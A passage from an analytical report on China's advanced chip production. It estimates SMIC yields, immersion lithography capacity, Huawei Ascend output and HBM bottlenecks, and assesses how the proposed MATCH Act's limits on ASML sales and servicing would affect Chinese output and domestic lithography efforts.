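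Die size explains much of the difference. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. A common approximation is:

yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

Tom's Hardware reports that SemiAnalysis estimates SMIC's 7 nm process has about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, around double the density of TSMC's N5 and N6. The table applies the formula to three of Huawei's dies, with TSMC's defect density set at half of SMIC's.

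| Die | Area | Yield at SMIC's density | Yield at TSMC's density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 phone chip | 140 mm² | 82% | 91% |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 57% | 76% |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 39% | 63% |

The insiders' 40 per cent yield almost exactly matches the formula's result for a 910C die. Their 80 per cent would fit a TSMC die of about 320 square millimetres, so the comparison may overstate SMIC's disadvantage by comparing a large die with a smaller one. A yield of 20 per cent on a 950 die would require about three times the defect density that SemiAnalysis estimates. That yield is plausible for a process still in trials but looks too low for one in mass production.

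The formula counts only random defects, and including other faults would lower the yield. It also ignores the common practice of selling damaged dies with their faulty parts switched off, and including those sales would raise the yield. SMIC doesn't publish yields. The defect density comes from SemiAnalysis, as does much of the other evidence on SMIC's output, so a mistake by SemiAnalysis would affect several estimates.

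The estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent comes from the same March 2025 item. If the premium applies to a wafer and SMIC's yield is half of TSMC's, each working SMIC die costs about 2.9 times as much as TSMC's. If SMIC's yield is 20 per cent and TSMC's is 80 per cent, it costs nearly six times as much. If the premium applies to a finished chip, it already includes the effect of SMIC's lower yield, and the chip costs only 40 to 50 per cent more.

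The Chinese government could subsidise chip production without EUV machines. SemiAnalysis calculated in an early 2023 article, *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, that doubling the lithography cost of a 14 nm-class wafer would raise its total cost by only about 19 per cent.

SMIC is also slower than TSMC. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar TSMC processes, according to Tom's Hardware. At that pace, wafers that SMIC starts after about April 2026 will not become processors until 2027.

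### Whether SMIC can shrink further

David Dai of Bernstein, a broker, told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the machines they have. Measurements of the Kirin 9030 partly support him. Double patterning on an immersion machine can print lines that repeat every 38 nm at the finest. SMIC's second-finest wires are already at that limit, and those in the next layer repeat every 40 nm, so both layers can shrink hardly any further with double patterning.

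SMIC could still switch those layers to quadruple patterning, which it already uses for its finest wires. Ahmad and Wagner sketch a possible N+4 process that does this and reaches about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, on a par with TSMC's 5 nm process. Moving the power connections to the back of the wafer might raise that to about 164 million. They consider each change plausible by itself but think the combination would make N+4 harder than N+3 was. Epoch AI expects SMIC to reach a 5 nm equivalent and then stay there until at least the end of the decade.

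Dai is therefore probably right about cheap improvements but too pessimistic about expensive ones. SMIC can keep shrinking its transistors for another generation or two, but each generation will require more exposures and etching and have lower yields. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC will meanwhile keep about twice SMIC's transistor density.

Without EUV machines, Huawei plans to increase transistor density by stacking layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. It aims for 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, but this figure counts the transistors in every layer and the area of only one. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that a stacked AMD design from 2026 already reaches 460 million when counted the same way. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend processor with stacked logic in 2030.

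### The immersion fleet

IO+ estimates that China has more than 300 immersion machines, Hindustan Times at least 340, and @lithos_graphein, the pseudonymous lithography engineer, 350. Hindustan Times calls them DUV machines, but its number can only refer to immersion models. ASML's China head said in 2023 that the company had about 1,400 lithography and measuring machines in the country, according to TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023).

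ASML's sales roughly support these numbers. The estimate that Chinese buyers bought about 90 machines in 2024 assumes that they bought 70 per cent of ASML's immersion machines that year. This share comes from *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigated the toolmakers, says only that China bought a majority.

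Chinese spending on ASML machines fell by about a tenth in 2025 and came to about €4 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the mix of machines stayed the same, China bought about 80 immersion machines in 2025 and 40 in those nine months. Adding the 90 from 2024 gives about 210 since the end of 2023. A current fleet of 340 would therefore have numbered about 130 at the end of 2023, which fits the report that it has more than doubled.

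Much of the growth happened while governments were still preparing their rules, before the Dutch licence requirement covered the NXT:1980i. Patel and colleagues point out that Dutch and Japanese controls often come six months after American ones or not at all, so Chinese companies can rush to order years' worth of equipment. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 24 to 46 per cent in the quarter after the first Dutch rule came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)*. ASML attributed the rise to a backlog of old orders, though rushed buying may also have contributed.

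The clearest case of stockpiling is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of DRAM that feed data to an AI processor. On 2 December 2024 BIS announced controls on HBM and gave companies until the end of the month to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, out of 11.4 million in total.

CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* says that China made its 7 nm chips on ASML machines stockpiled before restrictions took effect. Stockpiling can't explain the first of these chips, because SMIC faced no deadline for buying the machines in 2022, but it matters more for production volumes in 2026. SMIC may also have upgraded its older machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, the Financial Times found that Chinese fabs were fitting older machines with better wafer stages,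 optics and sensors bought through secondary channels.

### How many wafers ninety machines can print

The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the 90 or so machines China bought in 2024 could support "several million" 7 nm-class wafers. It doesn't show the full calculation, but it gives most of the inputs:

1. A machine that prints 275 wafers an hour, every hour of the year, makes about 2.4 million exposures.
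2. Ninety machines make about 216 million.
3. A 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps. If a fab quadruples 12 of them, it adds 36 exposures, for a total of about 116.
4. Dividing 216 million by 116 gives about 1.9 million wafers a year.

If the 12 layers needed only two exposures each, the total would be 92 exposures per wafer, and the machines could print about 2.3 million wafers a year. Neither this total nor the one for 116 exposures reaches "several million", and both assume that the machines run all year without stopping. If maintenance, mask changes and idle time cut output to 60 per cent of the maximum (an assumed figure, not a sourced one), 90 machines would print about 1.1 million wafers at 116 exposures each.

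This works out to about 12,500 wafers per machine per year. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that SMIC's fleet of just over 100 DUV machines could print well over 100,000 7 nm wafers a month, or more than 12,000 per machine per year. The two estimates are close, although SemiAnalysis included dry machines and didn't show its calculation.

The figure of 116 exposures is probably too high for immersion machines, because a fab prints the coarser layers on dry ones. A generous estimate assumes that immersion machines print only the 12 finest layers, four times each. The ninety machines could then process 4.5 million wafers a year at full speed, or 2.7 million at 60 per cent, which would justify the American Enterprise Institute's phrase. This estimate leaves out at least three more wiring layers in the Kirin 9030, with lines every 80 to 82 nm, each of which needs one immersion exposure. A range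 of one to three million wafers a year seems fair.

The number of exposures is also uncertain because teardowns of SMIC's chips are consistent with self-aligned patterning, in which the machine prints coarse lines once and the fab multiplies them by depositing and etching films. The fab needs further exposures to cut the lines to length, but it may not need four per layer. The figure of 80 steps is uncertain as well, because it comes from a 2016 article written before most 7 nm production began.

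All of this assumes that the ninety machines do nothing else. Chinese companies also bought them for DRAM, flash memory and 28 nm chips.

### How many machines Huawei needs

Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. A standard 300 mm wafer holds about 143 dies of the 950's size or about 80 of the 910C's, excluding partial dies at the edge. The table shows how many wafers and immersion machines 1.6 million working dies would take. It uses the high count of 116 exposures per wafer, so it should overstate the number of machines needed.

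| Die | Yield | Wafers | Machines at full speed | Machines at 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 40% | 28,000 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Ascend 950 | 20% | 56,000 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Ascend 910C | 40% | 50,000 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 910C | 20% | 100,000 | 4.8 | 8.0 |

Even the worst case needs only eight of about 340 machines. In practice SMIC would spread the work over more machines, because each tends to be used for certain layers, but the total machine time would be the same.

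Huawei may produce more than planned. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million processors, containing about 3 million dies. SMIC would need 64,000 to 129,000 wafers and five to ten machines to make them all. Patel and colleagues conservatively put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, or 720,000 a year. Huawei's processors would take 9 to 18 per cent of that. Making all 720,000 wafers would take about 58 machines, roughly a sixth of the national fleet.

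Lithography would become a real limit at a much larger scale. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2026 output to equal 23 million H100s, Nvidia's 2022 AI processor, and rates Huawei's Ascend 950 at roughly half an H100. To match that output, Huawei would need 46 million processors, containing 92 million dies. At a 40 per cent yield, making them would take about 130 immersion machines and 1.6 million wafers, more than twice SMIC's yearly capacity at 7 nm and below.

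These numbers support both sides of the argument over the MATCH Act. A ban on new machines would hardly reduce Huawei's output in the next few years, because SMIC already has many times more machines than it needs to make Huawei's processors. But the sponsors are right that case-by-case licensing cannot keep immersion machines out of AI production, since a fab would need to divert only ten from a mature line to make AI chips.

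### What limits output instead

SMIC makes Huawei's phone chips and its Ascend AI chips with the same processes, so the two compete for wafers. At the yields in the first table, one wafer gives about 370 Kirin 9030 phone chips, or enough dies for about 16 Ascend 910Cs or 40 Ascend 950s.

Patel and colleagues say that SMIC gives Ascend a fairly small share of its capacity because phone chips are better business. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips that aimed to make 500,000 in 2026, also depends on SMIC, according to Tom's Hardware. Supply may increase as other fabs start up. Huawei is building its own fabs, and SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to a Hua Hong company at the government's direction, Ahmad and Wagner report.

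In September 2025 Patel and colleagues identified high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the main bottleneck. They estimated that SMIC could make enough dies for over 5 million Huawei 910C processors in 2026, while CXMT would make enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000. They doubted that Huawei could reach one million processors without more foreign memory.

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million is higher mainly because Huawei designed one version of the 950 to use slower, more plentiful memory. This version accounts for half of the total. Another 430,000 are 910Cs that use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. Of the rest, about 240,000 processors use Chinese HBM and 80,000 use smuggled HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026.

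Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would produce 257,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2026, but Epoch AI expects it to devote only about 30,000 a month to HBM by the end of the year. CXMT is short of the equipment that makes vertical connections through the dies and stacks them, and more lithography machines would not remove that bottleneck. But CXMT does need immersion machines to expand its DRAM production. Since it processes over four times as many wafers as SMIC does at 7 nm and below, a ban on new machines might affect Chinese memory sooner than Chinese processors.

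**Packaging.** Huawei's 950 processor combines two computing dies with memory in a single package, and one faulty connection can ruin them all. Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its processors between the 950 and the 970, due in late 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to add only about 20 per cent to density, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more of them in each package, both of which make a failure more expensive.

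**Other equipment.** Self-aligned patterning replaces some exposures with deposition and etching, which need machines that American companies cannot sell to advanced Chinese fabs. According to CNAS, Chinese firms bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest allied suppliers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. They may therefore have stockpiled these tools too. Every fab also needs photoresist, and SemiAnalysis noted in 2023 that a handful of Japanese companies made most of it. If Japan stopped supplying it, Chinese fabs would eventually be unable to use any of their immersion machines.

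### Evidence that could settle it

The number of exposures is the easiest input to check. TechInsights has reconstructed the full set of masks for the Kirin 9030 Pro and the type of patterning on each layer, and sells the results in its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. A subscriber could use them to replace the 2016 step count and work out how many exposures need an immersion machine.

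Yield is harder to establish from outside, because laboratories can examine only the chips that passed testing. Taking apart Ascend 950s from different months would at least show who made the dies and how many dies have parts switched off. ASML knows which fab holds each of its machines. If ASML or the Dutch government published how many are in fabs that run N+2 or N+3, outsiders would no longer have to guess how many are available for making advanced chips.

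Huawei's shipments in 2027 will provide another test of whether memory is the limit. If it is, shipments should follow CXMT's HBM output once the foreign stockpile runs out, however many wafers SMIC adds. If HBM becomes plentiful and shipments still don't rise, the limit is more likely to be SMIC's wafer output, its yield or packaging. Only a shortage of wafers would support the view that lithography machines are limiting Huawei, and even then the cause might be a shortage of etching tools at SMIC.

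## Whether the controls speed up China's own lithography machines

SMIC prints Huawei's processors on foreign immersion machines, and the argument over the MATCH Act depends partly on how soon SMIC could use Chinese ones. ASML's executives and the Dutch government warn that a ban would make this happen sooner. Moolenaar and other sponsors expect China to push ASML out whatever the West does, so they see little to lose from a ban. @lithos_graphein disagrees with both and thinks Chinese machines will stay out of advanced fabs for as long as ASML can sell immersion machines there.

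Export controls could lead China to put more effort into its own lithography machines, to produce a usable one sooner, or both. There is fair evidence that they have increased the effort, but much weaker evidence that they have brought a good machine closer.

### Prototypes and production machines

Unlike a laboratory prototype, a production machine has to print thousands of wafers with steady overlay, and its maker has to build many copies that behave alike. No Chinese company is known to have done this with an immersion or EUV machine.

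| Machine | Latest reported state | Volume production | Target, and who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Micro Electronics, dry, 90 nm class | On sale | Yes | None needed |
| Shanghai Micro Electronics, immersion, 28 nm class | Announced in 2023, never deployed | No | No current date |
| Yuliangsheng, immersion, 28 nm class | On test at SMIC since 2025 | No | Production lines from 2027 (Financial Times) |
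| Aishengna, immersion, 28 nm class | First five delivered for testing | No | About 20 machines in 2027 (unnamed insiders) |
| Shenzhen EUV prototype | Makes EUV light but no chips | No | Working chips by 2028 (government) or 2030 (people close to the project) |

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has the longest record of the companies in the table, and it is not encouraging. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes a government contract that SMEE won in December 2025, worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million), for a dry machine with an overlay of 15 nm. ASML's NXT:1980Fi achieves 2.5 nm. An anonymous industry expert quoted in The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США* says SMEE has been promising a 28 nm machine "in half a year" for about ten years. The expert also repeats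 a rumour that SMEE's 90 nm machine worked so badly that Chinese fabs kept buying from ASML.

Yuliangsheng, founded in Shanghai in 2022, built the machine that SMIC is testing. The company is an affiliate of SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed equipment maker. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's largest chipmaker testing first homegrown immersion DUV litho tool*, the Financial Times compared the machine to ASML's NXT:1950i of 2008, which had a resolution of 38 nm and an overlay of 2.5 nm. If these figures are comparable with those in the Dutch rules, the best Chinese design resembles a machine that ASML could still ship to China without a Dutch licence. The article suggests that SMIC had probably only begun printing test patterns in 2025. It also predicts that Chinese machines will not make chips below 10 nm before 2030, because multiple patterning at that level would need a significantly redesigned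 machine.

In 2023 two state-owned shareholders set up Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in capital. It has since absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). ASML's shares fell 8 per cent on 27 July 2026, when The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported the production, without naming the company. "Mass production" overstates a plan for about five machines that year. Even 20 machines in 2027 would be only about a fifth of the 95 DUV machines China imported in 2025, a figure TrendForce takes from a Hong Kong news agency.

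Three days after that first report, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and that fabs were checking them. It is unclear whether the five include the three test machines that Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered by late 2025. Nobody has published the machines' overlay or speed. JP Morgan's analysts pointed out that a few machines are very different from equipment fit for high-volume manufacturing, which also has to be reliable over thousands of wafer runs.

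### The EUV prototype

According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), the Shenzhen team completed its prototype in early 2025. The team made it many times larger than an ASML machine to get more power. The prototype's main weakness is its optics, because the researchers have struggled to obtain mirrors like those Zeiss makes for ASML.

The light source is also a problem. Tom's Hardware describes two Chinese research groups working on sources for EUV machines. One, led by the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, converts 3.42 per cent of its laser's energy into usable light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5 per cent. The other, at Harbin Institute of Technology, has reached about 100 watts, compared with about 600 for ASML's production sources. A machine with a weak source may still print chips, but each exposure takes longer, so it processes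 fewer wafers.

ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, delivered a machine to a customer in 2010 and reached mass production in about 2017, according to Techzine's *How close is China's EUV project to eliminating ASML's monopoly?* At that pace, a prototype completed in 2025 would lead to mass production in about 2041, or in about 2033 at twice the pace. The Chinese team should be faster than ASML, because it knows that the technology works and has hired people who helped build it. But its target dates, 2028 and 2030, are both for the first working chips, and mass production could take years longer.

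Chinese announcements about lithography also call for some skepticism. CSIS explains that local governments, universities and companies compete for Beijing's money and attention, which encourages them to exaggerate. For example, officials advertised the precision of a Hangzhou machine that draws patterns with an electron beam, but it draws them point by point and is far too slow for mass production. The reports on Aishengna and the Shenzhen prototype come from unnamed insiders rather than press releases, so they are less likely to be boasts, but outsiders cannot check them.

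### How much local equipment Chinese fabs buy

Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of chipmaking equipment sales in China rose from less than 10 per cent in 2021 to more than 25 per cent in 2026, Hindustan Times reports. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts the share at 8 per cent in 2021 and 23.2 per cent in 2025, and forecasts 39 per cent for 2030.

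The China Semiconductor Industry Association gives a much higher figure of 35 per cent for 2025, according to *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026). The association may be counting machines instead of the money spent on them, which would raise the share if Chinese machines are cheaper. It also has an interest in showing that the industry beat Beijing's target of 30 per cent.

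Chinese toolmakers can gain market share without Chinese fabs buying less from abroad. *China Semicap*, a Bernstein report (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), puts local toolmakers' sales at $11 billion in 2025, up 49 per cent, and imports at $39.2 billion, up 3 per cent. An earlier version of its model, reprinted in the report, had forecast a local share of 28 per cent for 2025, but the actual share was about 22 per cent. Local sales slightly beat the $10 billion forecast, while foreign sales exceeded the $25 billion forecast by more than half. Bernstein's current forecast of a 43 per cent local share in 2028 assumes that imports will stay flat, so it could also prove too high.

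The share varies greatly by type of equipment. The table's figures for Chinese purchases come from Tom's Hardware and TrendForce, and its world figures come from an analysis by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Washington research centre where Feldgoise works.

| Type of tool | Local share of Chinese purchases, 2025 | Chinese share of world sales, 2019 | Chinese share of world sales, 2024 |
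|---|---|---|---|
| Etching (world figures include cleaning) | Over 40% | Under 3% | Almost 9% |
| Deposition | Over 40% | 2% | 7% |
| Measurement | 25% | Not given | Not given |
| Lithography | 18% | Close to zero | Close to zero |

The 18 per cent for lithography probably counts machines, because it is hard to believe as a share of spending. ASML sold about €8 billion of machines to China in 2025. If that were 82 per cent of the market, local makers would have sold about €1.8 billion, or roughly 130 machines at the price of SMEE's December contract. CSET found that Dutch and Japanese companies made 96 per cent of world lithography sales in 2024, which leaves little room for Chinese sales on that scale. According to Tom's Hardware, the 18 per cent consists mostly of tools for older chips and for packaging.

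Chinese companies are also weaker in the more difficult types of equipment within the other categories. CSET estimates that they have less than 1 per cent of the world market for atomic layer deposition equipment, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time and matters most for advanced chips.

### Whether the controls caused the rise

China was trying to build lithography machines long before the Dutch government let ASML's EUV licence lapse in 2019. CSIS notes that an earlier national science plan had named lithography as a strategic technology. The state began its largest programme of support for the chip industry in 2014, and if The Insider's expert is right, SMEE was promising a 28 nm machine by about 2016. Some of the progress since 2019 would therefore have happened without the controls.

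CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls made Chinese fabs much more willing to buy local equipment because foreign supply now looked uncertain. Through 2021, the fabs had bought little of it despite years of state funding, because they preferred foreign tools. American toolmakers told CSIS that their Chinese customers were designing out their tools, which slowed the growth of their sales in China.

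The timing fits this account only loosely. In Bernstein's figures, the local share rose from 7 per cent in 2021 to 12 per cent in 2022. Lin and colleagues note that most Chinese toolmakers record a sale about a year after the order, so fabs must have placed many of the 2022 orders before BIS introduced its main controls that October. The fabs might have been reacting to the listing of SMIC in December 2020, but the rise could also reflect better tools or more subsidies.

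The order in which different kinds of fab switched to local tools is better evidence. Until 2025, according to Lin and colleagues, the rise came mainly from advanced logic and NAND makers, which had the most urgent need. The American rules had hit those fabs hardest. Makers of mature logic chips followed in 2026, as local tools improved. Bernstein expects DRAM makers to shift sharply in 2027, as they move away from American suppliers. This pattern suggests that controls drove the early buying and that quality now drives more of it. From the end of 2025, Beijing's requirement that fabs buy half of their equipment locally makes the reasons for buying harder to identify, though the requirement may itself be a response to the controls.

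China's lithography machines lag behind its etching tools, which also seems to support CSIS. After 2022, American companies could not supply etching tools to advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML could still sell those fabs many immersion machines, so the fabs had less reason to look for local lithography machines. However, lithography machines are also much harder to build, so local etching tools would probably have arrived first even if the controls had treated both alike.

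The EUV project comes closest to a case without foreign competition, because ASML has never sold an EUV machine in China. Reuters says the prototype came out of a six-year government initiative, so the work began at about the time the Dutch blocked the sale. In 2019 China also launched a drive to recruit chip experts from abroad, with signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). But Reuters's sources on the project said export restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years. The ban seems to have led China to devote more money and staff to EUV while preventing it from getting the best parts.

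### What economists have measured

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, gives the clearest estimate of how Chinese companies respond to controls. It studies a 2007 American rule that restricted exports of civilian goods with military uses. US officials first proposed to cover 77 categories of goods and then dropped 18, so the economists could compare Chinese companies that imported the restricted goods with companies that imported goods in the dropped categories.

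Companies that depended on the restricted goods sharply cut their imports of them. Compared with the other group, their research spending rose by 49.1 per cent, their patents by 41.3 per cent and the number of inventors working for them by 30.4 per cent. Patents in technologies related to the restricted goods rose by 65.1 per cent.

These are large effects, but they may not carry over to lithography. Officials chose which goods to drop partly by how much of the trade American exporters held, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Only the United States imposed the rule, so a Chinese company could often have bought a similar product in Europe or Japan while it developed its own. The MATCH Act is meant to prevent such purchases. Researchers can also file patents long before they have a working machine. Lin Nan's team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, while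 its source still fell well short of commercial efficiency.

Studies of the Entity List reach conflicting results. Some find that listed Chinese companies file fewer and weaker patents, mainly because they work less with American inventors. Others find more patents and more research spending, both at the listed companies and at their Chinese suppliers. A Chinese lithography maker gains customers when ASML has to leave, but it loses access to foreign parts and expertise if it is listed itself.

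*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) studies fields of technology instead of companies. It compares patent applications before and after US restrictions, in the fields they targeted and in others. In China, only American applicants filed significantly less in the targeted fields, by 12 to 40 per cent. Chinese applicants did not file significantly less at home, but their overseas filings fell. The paper's tentative explanation is that Chinese companies that had relied on American customers had less reason to innovate once that market shrank.

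Based on these studies, a wider ban would probably raise Chinese research spending on lithography. None of them measures whether a company finishes a product as complex as an immersion machine, or how much sooner it does so.

### Whether ASML's sales keep Chinese machines out

@lithos_graphein makes the strongest opposing claim, that selling China some immersion machines stops any rival from entering the market. He also argues that estimates of a Chinese equivalent to the banned immersion machines by 2030 are wrong. He points to Nikon, which cannot get its immersion machines into advanced fabs even though he considers them as good as ASML's. If Nikon can't do it with decades of experience, he reasons, a Chinese start-up has no chance while ASML's machines are available.

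The controls could plausibly speed up China's own lithography machines by pushing Chinese fabs to buy them. Machines from different makers distort the image in slightly different ways, so a fab that prints one layer on a Nikon machine and the next on an ASML machine has more trouble lining them up. A fab full of ASML machines therefore has a good reason to buy another. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) also identifies the lack of close feedback from fabs as Chinese toolmakers' critical barrier at advanced nodes.

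But Nikon is a poor model for Aishengna. TSMC can choose the machine that suits it best without worrying that the Dutch government will cut it off. SMIC has good reason to accept a worse machine as insurance, and the Chinese government can order it to do so. Aishengna may therefore find customers that Nikon could not, even if its machines are much worse than Nikon's.

There is also a small counterexample in China itself. TrendForce reports that SMEE has begun to replace foreign competitors in i-line machines, an old type that uses 365 nm light, even though ASML, Nikon and Canon are free to sell them to most Chinese fabs. But CSET puts SMEE's share of the world i-line market at only 4 per cent, and overlay matters much less for the chips these machines make.

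The argument is more convincing for the most advanced chips. A 28 nm fab could probably use a mediocre Chinese machine for some layers. A 7 nm fab needs several closely aligned exposures on one layer, and as long as it has ASML machines that can do this, it has little reason to risk its wafers on anything else. ASML's sales might therefore hold back Chinese machines at 7 nm for years without keeping them out of 28 nm fabs.

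@lithos_graphein also warns that a ban on servicing would let Chinese engineers learn from the machines ASML left behind, which would help a rival separately from the loss of competition.

### What would tell the explanations apart

The most useful evidence would come from a Chinese fab that can still buy ASML machines, such as one that makes only 28 nm chips and can expect a Dutch licence. If Chinese fabs would adopt Chinese machines even without the controls, this fab should start ordering Aishengna's in quantity for production once they work. If ASML's sales keep Chinese machines out of production, the fab will accept a few test machines to please officials and keep using an NXT:1980 for its important work.

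Repeat orders would be more informative than first deliveries, because the state can arrange a first purchase. If a fab ordered ten more machines after a year of use, without pressure from its local government, that would be strong evidence against @lithos_graphein's view. Tom's Hardware suggests looking for production wafers made on an Aishengna machine, with published speed and yield, and for deliveries close to the 20 planned for 2027. Those would show that the machine is good enough to sell, but not whether fabs bought it for its quality, to comply with the local-purchase rule, or out of fear of a ban.

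The MATCH Act would remove this test, since Chinese fabs could no longer choose ASML immersion machines. The nearest substitute would be to compare Aishengna's output after the ban with the 20 machines it had planned before it. That baseline is imperfect because the plan became public more than three months after the bill was introduced, so Aishengna may already have taken the bill into account.

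Both versions of the bill would also restrict foreign parts for Chinese toolmakers such as Aishengna. Tom's Hardware reports that many of Aishengna's critical components come from Japan and that supplier delays held its 2026 output to about five machines. If Aishengna gained dozens of new orders after a ban but still built only a few machines a year, a shortage of parts would be limiting production, and ASML's absence would have done little to speed it up.

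## What happens to machines already in China if servicing stops

Chinese fabs already have more than 300 immersion machines from ASML, while Aishengna hopes to build about 20 in 2027. The fabs' output over the next several years will therefore depend mostly on maintaining ASML's machines, which is largely ASML's job. Under the MATCH Act, ASML would need American permission to keep servicing the machines in the fabs that the bill targets. Supporters of a wider ban expect the machines to deteriorate without ASML. @lithos_graphein expects Chinese companies to take over the maintenance and learn from it how to build their own machines.

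In April 2024, well before the bill, the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive equipment they had sold to China before the Dutch controls began, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). ASML already faced a partial limit on servicing. In Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*, Wennink, then chief executive, said of the restricted machines, "We can service them, but not with U.S. content." He added that this affected only a limited number of systems and that ASML could service everything else it had sold.

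### What keeps an immersion machine running

Some parts wear out, such as the laser's gas chamber. The laser makes its light with electrical discharges that erode the electrodes in the chamber, so engineers have to replace the chamber periodically. Other parts become less accurate, such as the wafer stage, the table that moves the wafer under the lens. The stage has to stop within a few nanometres of the right place. As it ages, vibration and heat make its position less certain, which worsens overlay, the alignment between patterns printed in separate exposures. This may barely affect a fab that prints 28 nm chips with single exposures, but one that aligns four exposures on a single layer will start scrapping wafers.

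| What the machine needs | Who supplies it now | What a fab could try without ASML |
|---|---|---|
| Laser parts | ASML's subsidiary Cymer | Take parts from other machines |
| Lens adjustment and optical parts | ASML, with optics from Zeiss | Hire independent engineers, buy used optics |
| Wafer stages and sensors | ASML | Buy used or locally made ones |
| Software updates | ASML | Keep running the old version |
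| Fault-finding and repair | ASML's engineers, often inside the fab | Use its own staff or former ASML staff |

The American Enterprise Institute estimates that specialised maintenance is needed about every six months, but it doesn't break the work down by part, and engineers also have to fix whatever fails between visits. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly 10,000 customer-support engineers who work twelve-hour shifts inside fabs around the world. Each trains for close to a year, in Taiwan, the United States and Germany, before working on a machine unsupervised. Much of the skill is hard to write down. For example, one engineer prevented a breakdown by feeling a slight warp in a cooling hose. The article is about EUV machines, and immersion machines are probably easier to maintain, but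 the same kind of knowledge must matter for both.

### The case that output would fall

Chinese fabs could not quickly replace most of this servicing. Without it, machines would probably lose precision first and stop working only later. IO+ predicts that yields would degrade within 12 to 18 months, and calls servicing the critical lever because CXMT and YMTC have already stockpiled machines. IO+ gives no source for its estimate, but the estimate is plausible if the American Enterprise Institute is right about the six-month maintenance interval, since a fab would by then have missed two or three rounds.

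CSIS expects an abrupt end to ASML's service to also reduce production capacity at the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC and push up memory prices, when buyers everywhere are already short of chips. The bill's supporters partly intend this, but some of the cost would fall on customers outside China.

A service ban would also affect machines already in China, which a sales ban cannot. Chinese buyers acquired about half of their immersion machines in 2024 and 2025, and without a service ban those machines could print chips well into the 2030s. This is the best argument for including servicing in the bill, but it assumes that nobody else could service the machines.

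### The case that China would gain

@lithos_graphein puts the fleet at about 350 machines worth over $25 billion, and argues that ASML's departure would in effect hand it to Aishengna, which could service the machines, take them apart and copy the components. He is more worried about the data the machines generate as they run, which ASML uses to improve its designs and which he says even the fabs cannot see. He argues that a Chinese company that obtained this data could build one of the immersion machines that China is barred from buying, and that no later change in export rules could undo that.

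Because he is anonymous, outsiders can't check whether he has worked in the field for 30 years or has a financial interest in ASML's Chinese business. Readers can assess the general reasoning behind much of his article for themselves, but only someone who has worked with the hidden data could say how far it would help a competitor.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, also predicts in CNA's *China’s home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* that pulling out ASML's engineers would give Chinese immersion efforts "a huge shot in the arm". He reasons that fabs that could no longer maintain their foreign equipment would have to adopt Chinese equipment sooner, and Chinese toolmakers would learn from its use, even if no one copied a foreign machine. But he also stresses how hard it is to build an immersion machine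 that runs all day, every day, for a year.

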